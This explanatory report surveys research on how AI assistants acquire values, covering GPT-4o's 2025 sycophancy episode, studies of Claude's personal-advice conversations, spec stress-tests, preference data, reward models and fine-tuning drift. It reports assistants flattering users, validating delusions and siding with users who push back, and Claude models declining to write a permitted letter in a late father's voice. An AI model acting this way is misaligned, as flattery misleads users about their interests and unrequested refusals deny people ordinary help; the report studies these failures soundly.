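OpenAI's checks missed the problem for several reasons. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Results on other tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the trial and released the update.

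On 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a release even when users' ratings are good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also planned to offer several default personalities, since one could not suit all its 500 million weekly users.

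The episode shows that a reply can please a user, pass the developer's harm checks and still be bad for the user. Encouraging a delusion is harmful, and OpenAI largely concluded that its checks were too narrow. But a broader definition of harm would not catch every case. For example, a guardrail that screens only the reply can't detect undeserved praise for a weak business plan, because it doesn't check the plan itself. OpenAI published no figures on how often the model behaved this way or how many people it affected, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

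### Approval and interests in other conversations

Anthropic has found similar behaviour in Claude. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them. The rate was 25 per cent in conversations about relationships and 38 per cent in those about spirituality. In a typical case, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. When users pushed back against Claude's answer, the rate was 18 per cent, twice the rate when they didn't.

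Anthropic then trained newer models on artificial conversations about relationships. It tested how models continued real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not attribute the improvement to this training.

The classifier checked for frankness and a willingness to challenge the user, so its results depend on a judgement about how much a good adviser should challenge people. That judgement is especially debatable for spirituality. An assistant that answers a believer's question from within their faith may be respecting their values, but a classifier could wrongly label the reply sycophantic. The 38 per cent may include some such replies.

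In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, to adopt moral judgments that aren't their own, or to act against their values. A Claude model rated 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for this. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Even the most common kind of severe case, in which Claude might distort the user's beliefs about reality, made up only 0.076 per cent of all conversations.

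The researchers also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Together with the GPT-4o episode, this is good evidence that immediate approval is an unreliable guide to people's interests.

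The evidence on values is weaker. Sharma and colleagues measured potential because, as they acknowledge, a transcript usually doesn't reveal a person's authentic values. They also acknowledge that some people may really want to defer to an assistant. Their accuracy check was also lenient. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

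### Where written rules leave room

Developers also write specifications, documents that set out how a model should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) examines how models behave when a specification doesn't settle the answer. The researchers, a different team from the one that created Community Alignment, built artificial requests from pairs of values that Huang and colleagues had found in real conversations. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

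Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 requests, each involving two values. Claude 4 Opus scored every reply on each value from 0 (strongly opposes) to 6 (strongly favours). The researchers measured disagreement on a request as the standard deviation of the 12 scores, using whichever value gave the larger figure. They counted 1.5 or more as high. For example, six replies scoring 5 and six scoring 2 give exactly 1.5. Over 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

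The team then had three models judge whether replies from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's specification. All five replies complied on 17.9 per cent of the requests where the five models disagreed strongly. In one example, a user in danger wanted to build a weapon for self-defence. All the models declined to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing more. On 5.1 per cent of these requests, none of the five complied, sometimes because the rules conflicted. The judges agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42.

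Where models disagreed, those from the same company often favoured the same values. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini and Grok emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. One user asked for a letter in the voice of their late father, with his favourite sayings and particular memories. Unlike most of the other models, three Claude models said they weren't comfortable writing as the father and offered their own condolences instead.

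The researchers designed the requests to create conflict, so the results don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. They also tested models from 2025 and did not ask people which replies they preferred. Still, when models differ from each other, at least one must differ from its users, whoever those users are. If the total variation distance between two models' answers to a request is 0.6, at least one model must be 0.3 or more from any given population, because two models that were both within less than 0.3 of it would be less than 0.6 apart. The actual distances can't be calculated from this study because it scored only one reply from each model.

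### What conversation records leave out

Researchers can use conversation records to estimate how often the model gives each kind of reply, but not what share of users favour it. A record contains the reply the user received, not the alternatives. Dissatisfied users may leave without complaining, and those who later regret following advice may never return to say so.

Privacy protections limit the analysis further. In *Values in the Wild*, the researchers received only grouped results and could usually relate only two features of a conversation at a time. They also discarded features that appeared in only one or a few conversations, which may have removed some unusual values. Outside researchers can't read the conversations to check the labels.

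Claude's users are also self-selected, not a representative sample of the public. People who strongly dislike an assistant's outlook may stop using it, which would make the remaining users look better served. The users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are an even smaller self-selected group.

Developers could fill part of this gap by showing users several replies and asking which they prefer. Immediate choices alone can be misleading, as the GPT-4o trial showed, so developers would also need to ask the same people weeks later whether the advice had served them well. Anthropic has proposed such follow-up interviews.

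## Where the remaining values come from: training data, preference data and reward models

In the studies of assistants' replies, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency, and Llama's ordinary replies leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. A perfect output filter can't produce such leanings, because it keeps the permitted replies in their original proportions. A model must acquire them in training, from pretraining text, example replies in supervised fine-tuning, or preference data. Preference data are the natural place to look first, since developers collect them to teach a model what people want.

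### The values in preference data

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven groups of values from papers in nine journals, most of them philosophical. Five researchers then assigned one value to each of 6,501 entries in HH-RLHF, the dataset from Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants. Each entry is a conversation that ends with either the reply a rater chose or the one they rejected. In a trial on 200 entries, the five agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85.

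The most common value was information seeking (37.0 per cent), which means wanting facts for immediate use, such as where to get a flu vaccine. Wisdom and knowledge, which means wanting to understand something, came next (30.7 per cent), followed by duty and accountability (9.5), civility and tolerance (7.6), empathy and helpfulness (6.1), and wellbeing and peace (5.9). Justice and the rights of people and animals came last, at 3.1 per cent.

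The researchers used these labels to train a classifier, which they ran on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. WebGPT Comparisons contains answers from an OpenAI model that could search the web, and Alpaca GPT-4 contains instructions with GPT-4's replies. In a check of 500 labels, the classifier was right on 84 per cent. The table gives the percentage of entries for the two most common values and the rarest.

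| Value | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84 | 33.71 | 78.17 | 66.56 |
| Information seeking | 31.71 | 31.82 | 5.67 | 26.45 |
| Justice and rights | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

About eight of WebGPT's 19,578 entries concern justice. Obi and colleagues worry that a model can't learn the many sides of justice from so few examples.

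These shares mostly describe what people asked about. A question about which branch of the military is largest counts as wisdom and knowledge whatever the reply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a similar pattern in the claims users make in three datasets. Factual claims dominated HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment, designed to capture differences in values, had relatively more moral and interpersonal content.

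In the examples Obi and colleagues give for the rarer values, someone wants to rob a dentist (duty), compares an ethnic group to rats (civility), or asks how to buy a slave (justice). If these examples are typical, a model trained on HH-RLHF is exposed to justice mainly as a reason to refuse harmful requests, and seldom as a consideration in ordinary ones.

The nearly identical figures for chosen and rejected replies don't establish that raters' choices had nothing to do with values. The classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each entry, and the two entries in a pair are the same until the final reply, so in a long conversation it may have processed the same text twice. Equal totals can also hide differences within pairs.

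A better test uses only pairs in which the two replies differ in a value. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, combined four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, and had a small Mistral model list the values in every reply. They counted the pairs in which a value appeared in one reply but not the other. The last column below is calculated from their counts. If a value had no influence on the choice, its figure would be 50 per cent.

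| Value | Pairs in which one reply expressed it | How often that reply won (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | 3,590 | 51.8 |
| Fairness | 12,418 | 50.6 |
| Creativity | 30,779 | 50.6 |
| Empathy | 66,509 | 46.8 |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 45.4 |
| Deception | 1,780 | 38.5 |
| Violence | 637 | 36.1 |

The human and model judges clearly disfavoured deception and violence, but their choices were close to chance for justice, fairness and creativity. Preference data like these would teach a model to avoid harm but give it little consistent guidance about permitted values.

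Labelling errors pull the figures towards 50 per cent. The effect could be large for empathy, where human checkers confirmed only 38 per cent of a sample of labels. They confirmed 79 per cent for justice, so errors probably don't explain the lack of a strong preference there. Opposite preferences in different datasets could still cancel out when the datasets are combined.

### Who makes the judgments

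Developers' instructions can influence preference data as much as raters' own values do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference optimization with a reward model.) OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions, answered raters' questions about difficult cases, and generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. The researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Users' preferences could not have been the standard under this procedure, even if the raters had perfectly represented those users.

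*Decoding Alignment* examined documents on six families of models and found that developers usually explain how raters compare replies, but say little about how they select and train raters or how the raters' backgrounds might affect the data. It also found that developers disclose less in recent documents than in earlier ones, and increasingly use text from models in place of human judgments.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, asked who was providing the data and whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still lists the first question as open. It adds that outsiders can't check whether raters' instructions had their intended effect on a commercial model's behavior, because developers don't disclose the process.

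Even a well-chosen rater may have no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up a preference on the spot, especially on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close verdicts, but the researchers found that inconsistent raters erred in a particular direction, so averaging over more of them would not cancel the errors.

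Raters with firm opinions may still choose a reply for its style. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people said they wanted from an assistant with the replies they rated highly. Ratings were associated at least as strongly with length, formatting and refusal language as with textual signs of the qualities people had named. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly choices in three datasets favoured various traits, with negative scores for traits that raters disfavoured. Longer replies scored between 0.16 and 0.34. Politeness scored about 0.15 in two of the datasets, PRISM and MultiPref, but 0.01 in votes from an online arena where users compare models. The arena votes also showed almost no preference for less harmful replies.

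### Whose opinions reward models favour

A reward model learns from these choices and then scores replies that no rater has seen. Lambert and colleagues noted that in early work, reward models agreed with people only about 60 to 75 per cent of the time. They also listed several assumptions that developers tend to make, including that a reward model contains no preferences except those in its training data.

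Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put opinion questions to seven open reward models. A reward model doesn't choose an answer, so Elle had it score each option c for a question and converted the scores r into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(r(c)) / sum of exp(r) over all the options

Elle then compared these probabilities with people's answers to questions from Pew Research Center surveys and PRISM. The comparison used the Wasserstein distance for ordered options and the Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered ones. The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how far two sets of probabilities are from their average. As in the survey studies, a score of 1 means a perfect match.

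Alignment with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, depending on the reward model. Alignment varied more between reward models than between groups, but the order of the groups, from most to least aligned, was fairly similar across the seven models. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67 across all groups, where 1 means identical order. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models' opinions were closest to those of people from the American South with less formal education.

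This appears to contradict Santurkar and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback moved language models towards liberal, educated and well-off Americans. The conversion of scores to probabilities may partly explain the difference. If a reward model scores all the options about equally, they get nearly equal probabilities, which will be closest to the answers of groups whose opinions are evenly spread. Elle's result could then mean that the reward models barely distinguished the options, not that they favoured southerners' opinions.

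The scale of the scores matters too. Scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 for three options become probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Multiplying every score by four keeps their order but changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. When training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the size of the differences between scores affects the resulting assistant. Elle argues that only relative comparisons matter, because reward models with the same rankings will produce the same assistant. That holds if training simply picks the highest-scoring reply, without the penalty.

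Elle also tested for stereotypes. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim run from an explosion, and the reward model scores possible answers about who planted the bomb. Some models tended to give the highest score to the stereotyped answer, while others tended to give it to the answer that it was impossible to know. One model did well on this test but consistently favoured stereotypes on another, so a good score on one test is weak evidence that a model avoids stereotypes in general.

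Telling a reward model which group to represent had little effect and usually made the match worse. A developer therefore can't count on adapting a reward model to a different population by changing its instructions. Elle collected most of the data in 2024 and tested one main question format, so newer reward models may respond differently.

### How fine-tuning changes a model's stance

Audits of data and reward models don't show how much an assistant learns from them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through training. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions drawn from PRISM on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o judged whether each reply supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with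 92.

The main measure, drift, is the change in the average probability of a stance between the start and the end of a training stage. If neutral replies rise from 30 to 50 per cent, the drift towards neutrality is 0.20.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on either WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT, or Alpaca, which contains artificial instructions and replies. The smaller Llama's neutrality on immigration rose by 0.38 with WildChat. With Alpaca, its neutrality rose by only 0.01, while its support for immigration rose by 0.15. The change with WildChat was almost complete after 9 per cent of the training steps.

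The datasets differ in much the same way as the models trained on them. In samples related to the test questions, 72.3 per cent of WildChat entries were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca entries were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so a developer could easily change a model's stance on immigration without intending to.

Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat is so neutral because GPT-3.5, which wrote many of its replies, tended to avoid taking sides. If they are right, one developer's cautious training can affect another developer's model through ordinary example conversations. This is one way harm removal could change permitted answers, although GPT-3.5's neutrality may have had other causes. Neutral replies may also suit users better, as the American studies of political slant suggested.

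### Is the later change "minimal"?

The researchers next trained the fine-tuned models on two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, in which a model scored the replies. They compared three methods:

- PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model;
- direct preference optimization, or DPO;
- SimPO, which has no penalty for moving away from the starting model but stops pushing once the preferred reply is more likely than the other by a set margin.

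Bhatia and colleagues report larger shifts from preference optimization than their conclusion of "minimal to no value drift" suggests. The table converts their published shifts for UltraFeedback into total variation distances between a model's stances before and after training.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.27 |

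A distance of 0.27 means that about one reply in four changed its stance, which a user could well notice. The share of neutral replies fell in all nine cases, so preference optimization partly counteracted the effect of fine-tuning on WildChat.

Fine-tuning the smaller Llama on WildChat shifted its stance on immigration by at least 0.38. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca shifted that stance by only about 0.16, less than the 0.18 shift from preference optimization with SimPO. Fine-tuning can therefore have a much larger effect than preference optimization, but the evidence doesn't show that it always does.

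### Widening the value gap

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller shifts to a narrow "value gap". The chosen and rejected replies in both preference datasets usually took a similar stance and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style. This agrees with the counts from Arora and colleagues and with the earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that independently sampled replies often don't include the kind of answer some people want.

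The researchers tested their explanation by widening the gap. They took 9,453 prompts from the two datasets and had a large Qwen model write two replies to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting reply was always the preferred one in one version of the data and always the rejected one in the other.

When the preference data favored support for immigration, DPO raised the smaller Llama's support by 0.53. When the data favored opposition, DPO moved the model toward opposition but did not make it the main stance. The fine-tuned model had rarely opposed immigration before DPO, and strengthening its existing stance was easier than reversing it. This fits the formula for preference optimization, which includes the starting model as a factor.

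The other methods fit the explanation less well. When the gap was wide, PPO left support for immigration unchanged and SimPO raised it by 0.15. On the ordinary UltraFeedback data, where the gap was narrow, the reported rises were 0.11 for PPO and 0.18 for SimPO. If a narrow gap were the only obstacle, a wide one should have produced larger shifts with every method. The UltraFeedback figures may describe a different model, but the comparison suggests that contrasting replies are not enough.

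Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to its penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, and they found larger shifts when they weakened the penalty. They report that changing SimPO's margin made little difference. A developer who collects better preference data may therefore see no benefit without also changing the training settings.

The experiment used models of at most 8 billion parameters. A footnote in the paper cites a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, who report a similar pattern in Google's Gemini models, where supervised fine-tuning was the main influence on safety behaviour. This is some reason to think the result extends to larger models.

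### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Christian and colleagues studied an influence that precedes both of these stages, the language model that developers usually adapt to build a reward model. They suspected that its values would carry over to the reward model, and examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma.

A reward model can score any text, so they gave each model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They used 54 questions, half of them about the worst thing instead of the greatest. Then they compared the rankings of words that psychologists had classified as expressing agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom"), or communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family").

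On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. On the negative questions the pattern reversed, as expected. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

Both Llama-based and Gemma-based models favoured communion over agency, but the Llama-based models did so less strongly. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Llama-based models had an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had averages of 5 and 0.

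Differences in preference data don't explain the result. One developer had trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with the same data, and the Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "love" while the Llama version gave them to forms of "freedom". The researchers found the same pattern in the underlying language models' probabilities for the words, before and after those models' post-training. In all 21 comparisons between a Llama model and a Gemma model, Llama leaned more towards "freedom" relative to "love". The gap generally grew with model size.

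### How much preference data it takes

The team also trained its own pairs of reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two shrank during the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. In separate runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, the gap was smaller with more data, and about 100,000 or more comparisons seemed necessary to counteract most of it.

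That number isn't a general threshold. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and 100,000 comparisons did not close their gap with either of the other families. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that group's training method preserves more of the original language model. Other values may also need more data than this one.

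If a developer builds the assistant and the reward model from the same model family, the assistant's base model may have the same leanings as the reward model. Optimization could then strengthen a leaning that no rater expressed.

The evidence doesn't show how large the effect is in full replies. Christian and colleagues note that using single words limits the questions they can ask. Their earlier search for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens found similar patterns, which they call preliminary evidence. But a search for extreme scores can turn up text that no assistant would write. When a reward model scores an ordinary paragraph about changing jobs, accuracy and length may affect the score much more than a slight preference for "freedom". The team did not test the effect directly by training assistants with its reward models and comparing their replies.

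### Political content in pretraining text

Llama's and Gemma's developers have not published all their pretraining text, so nobody can trace "freedom" and "love" to particular documents. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied models whose training data are public. They took large samples from six datasets and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, counting everything non-political as neutral.

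| Dataset | Stage | Left (per cent) | Right (per cent) | Left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 examples | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 comparisons | Preference optimization | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

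The post-training data contain less political text than the pretraining data, but that text leans further left. The classifier missed left-leaning news articles more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text could be higher. The study didn't compare the text with the views of a population, so a ratio above 1 doesn't show that the text is to the left of the public.

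Ceron and colleagues also compared the documents' and models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and found an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already about 0.91 in the base model and rose only to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. They infer that models come to match their data mostly during pretraining, but acknowledge that a correlation can't prove this.

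Another reason for caution is that each correlation rests on only eight issues, and the positions in the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. A model would therefore match a dataset it was not trained on almost as well as its own training data. The result is consistent with models learning their politics from pretraining text, but it would look much the same if something else had pushed every model in the same direction.

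The datasets are politically similar even though their creators filtered them in different ways and to different degrees. Ceron and colleagues conclude that such curation changes the strength of some positions but not the overall direction. This suggests that ordinary filtering leaves a corpus's political outlook largely in place. But the datasets also come from different sources, so isolating the filter's effect would require comparing the same text before and after filtering.

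### Training a model towards a chosen value

Developers might also try to deliberately change the values that ordinary training data may change by accident. Arora and colleagues tried this with 15 values, including empathy, honesty, creativity and, for comparison, deception and violence. For each value, they used the pairs of replies in which only one expressed it, and always marked that one as preferred, reversing the original judgment where necessary. They then used DPO to train eight models of 8 to 13 billion parameters each.

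The measure of success was how often the trained model expressed the target value in replies to 6,360 requests about political issues. The table gives averages over the 15 values for three of the finished assistants and one base model.

| Model | No change | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 assistant | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
| Mistral assistant | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |
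| Llama 3.1 assistant | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.1 base model | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |

Training alone hardly affected the finished assistants, whereas instructing them to express the value had a large effect. The training effect was weaker than the 0.53 shift that Bhatia and colleagues achieved with DPO. Their paired replies took opposite sides on an issue, while two replies that differ in empathy may otherwise be very similar. Arora and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters, which takes less compute.

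Some values were much easier to instil than others. With training and instruction combined, justice appeared in about half of replies after training on 3,590 pairs, but curiosity appeared in 14 per cent after training on 15,758. Requests about political issues offer more occasions for justice than for curiosity, which could explain much of the difference. The results also depended on the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, with creativity appearing in 51 per cent of replies under the weakest penalty and 10 per cent under the strongest.

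### Side effects

Models trained to express one value also expressed others. Those trained for creativity expressed innovation, those trained for justice expressed fairness, and those trained for honesty expressed respect and transparency. The models' general knowledge and mathematical ability barely changed.

Refusals changed more. On a test of harmful requests, models with values such as empathy, honesty and legality refused more often than the originals, and models with deception or violence refused less often. Creativity reduced refusals even more than deception and violence did. A developer who tried to make an assistant more imaginative could therefore make it refuse fewer harmful requests, without training it on any harmful text. Similarly, when Choi and colleagues tuned a model to profiles of human values, its continuations became more toxic.

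All 15 values made the models use more empathetic language and validate users more, which Arora and colleagues see as a risk of sycophancy. Even an open-minded assistant, if it agrees too readily, may please users while serving their interests less well, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

The researchers reported these side effects mainly for models that received both the training and the instruction. Since the instruction had by far the larger effect on the assistants' values, it may also have caused many of the side effects. The researchers used a model to judge whether each reply complied with a harmful request and whether it used human-like language. No users said whether they preferred the changed models.

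### What each stage contributes

Christian and colleagues emphasize pretraining, while Bhatia and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning the dominant influence. These conclusions are compatible because Bhatia and colleagues measured how far a training stage moves a given model, and Christian and colleagues measured how much two models still differ after the same training.

An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose one base model is neutral on immigration 30 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and the same fine-tuning raises these figures to 66 and 72 per cent. Fine-tuning has moved the models by 36 and 32 points, far more than the original 10-point difference between them. But 6 points of that difference remain, and anyone who compared the two finished models would correctly trace them to pretraining.

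Pretraining appears to give a model its initial leanings, some of which persist through later training. Fine-tuning can quickly change how the model handles a contested question, including whether it takes a side. Training on ordinary preference data shapes the model's style and helps it avoid some harms, but the effects on other values are smaller and less predictable. The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning, where researchers changed the data and observed the result. The evidence on pretraining comes from comparing existing models whose developers made many different choices.

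How much of this a developer can change depends on whether it pretrains its own models. A developer that does can change the training text, but this is expensive, and nobody has shown which text would produce a given outlook. One that builds on someone else's base model can only choose a different base model, and Christian and colleagues argue that it should consider values as well as performance when choosing.

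Fine-tuning examples are easier to change. A developer can count how many support each side or stay neutral, as Bhatia and colleagues did, and replace some of them before training. Changing preference data takes more work, because the developer needs replies that differ in the relevant value, raters who represent the intended users, and training settings that let the model's values shift. Giving the model an instruction takes the least work. It was also the most effective option for the finished assistants that Arora and colleagues tested, but it didn't work on base models or reliably steer Elle's reward models.

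None of these methods determines which values the model should have. Bhatia and colleagues could label either the reply supporting immigration or the reply opposing it as preferred, and a developer who deliberately writes contrasting replies must also choose which to label as preferred.

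## Whose values should be the standard

The same model can be close to one group's values and far from another's. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the same default reply from Llama suited Americans much better than Indians because the two groups' values differed.

Gabriel argues that nobody can work out what an AI system ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, since people can be mistaken. Discovering the true moral theory wouldn't settle the matter either, because reasonable people would still disagree with it, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on them. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

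### The user's own preferences

An assistant could take each user's preferences as its standard. Users usually know their situation best and live with the result, and no majority or company imposes its outlook on them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives a related reason for having models follow instructions within limits. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

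One default can't suit every user, so a developer who adopts this standard needs information about each person. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, collected it from 959 people in the United States with a 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values. Each person received a score u for each of 19 values, which was positive if the value mattered more to them than their values did on average. For each request, a language model rated the relevance r of each value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then calculated:

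priority = u × r

They instructed the assistant to emphasize the two highest-priority values and to play down relevant values with negative scores. In an invented example, a user scores 1.2 on self-direction, 0.4 on benevolence and −0.8 on security, and asks whether to leave a steady job to start a charity. If the relevance ratings are 1, 0.5 and 1, the priorities are 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8. The assistant would emphasize independence and helping others, and give less weight to the steady income.

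Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested 152 of the profiles on 1,501 artificial dilemmas. Naming the relevant values produced replies that matched a person's priorities better than describing the whole profile or giving the person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Adding direct preference optimization worked best. The researchers measured the values expressed in the replies and did not try to predict which replies people would choose, so a reply that matches a profile may not please the person it describes. In a sample of real conversations, a quarter of the requests for personal advice involved a conflict between values, so the need for something like this method is fairly common.

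*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are a poor foundation for aligning an assistant with even one person. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so those preferences change with context and experience. People can weigh price against quality when they buy groceries, but they may have no settled way to compare two careers or two ways of life. In such cases there is no complete ranking for an assistant to learn.

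A more familiar objection is that users sometimes want to harm themselves or others. The usual reply is to limit what users can ask for. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), by Hannah Kirk and colleagues, proposes three tiers. Governments set restrictions that nobody can change, providers may add their own, and users adapt the model within what remains. This deals with the worst requests, but it makes users' preferences the standard only within limits that governments and companies set.

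### What the user would want on reflection

GPT-4o's sycophancy showed that people can like replies that are bad for them. A developer could instead aim for what users would want if they were informed and thinking clearly, or for their wellbeing. Gabriel notes that people disagree less about wellbeing than about most moral questions. Most accounts of wellbeing include health, security, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth.

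The main objection is that somebody has to decide what a user would want or what is good for them. A developer that corrects the preferences it observes is no longer just reporting what users want. Even with better information, a person can still want to hurt someone. People may also rank the elements of wellbeing differently. A user who gives up a secure career for religious life may be trading security for something that a developer's measure leaves out.

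Choosing a standard is also harder because people's values change over time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish learning more about what one already wants from a real change in values. If someone takes up a new way of life, their later preferences are not just better-informed versions of the earlier ones. An assistant that serves the earlier preferences may hold the person back, and one that serves the later ones has a reason to steer the person towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

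Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that when a choice is hard, the assistant need only help the person understand the options, without pretending to know which is best. Anthropic's proposed follow-up interviews could also test part of this standard without a theory of wellbeing. The answers would still be preferences, but people would have formed them knowing the consequences.

### The spread of views in a population

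A public assistant could instead reflect the views of everyone it serves. Researchers can measure those views with surveys, and this standard leaves out no view that a sizeable group holds. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) adds the argument that any one answer to a controversial question will omit relevant considerations, so always giving the same answer may be unfair. A model could vary its answers, or list in one reply the few answers that together best represent what people want.

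To apply this standard, a developer has to decide which population counts. Conitzer and colleagues begin with everyone an AI system affects, not just its users. This includes an employee whose manager asks the system for help with dismissing them. Small children and animals can't easily state their preferences, so others might have to represent them.

A more serious objection is that a population can be wrong or unjust. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider raters who are mostly insensitive to antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images. Giving every rater equal weight would teach a model that such content is harmless. In another of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, and they outvote the copyright holders.

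Developers could respond by giving some people's views more weight than others'. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing the raters most directly affected by a harm, giving priority to the strongest objection, or letting copyright holders veto copying. Their moral reason is that some claims deserve priority, and their practical reason is that the people most affected often know most about the harm. Both are good reasons, but a developer who uses them is applying a principle about whose objections matter, and that principle doesn't come from the distribution of views.

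### Adding up preferences and voting

Instead of reproducing a range of views, a developer might combine them into one decision. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi offers a formal case for adding people's preferences together. It assumes that everyone, including the AI system, follows the standard axioms of choice under uncertainty, and that people share the same beliefs. It also assumes that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system's utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of the n people's utilities:

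U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

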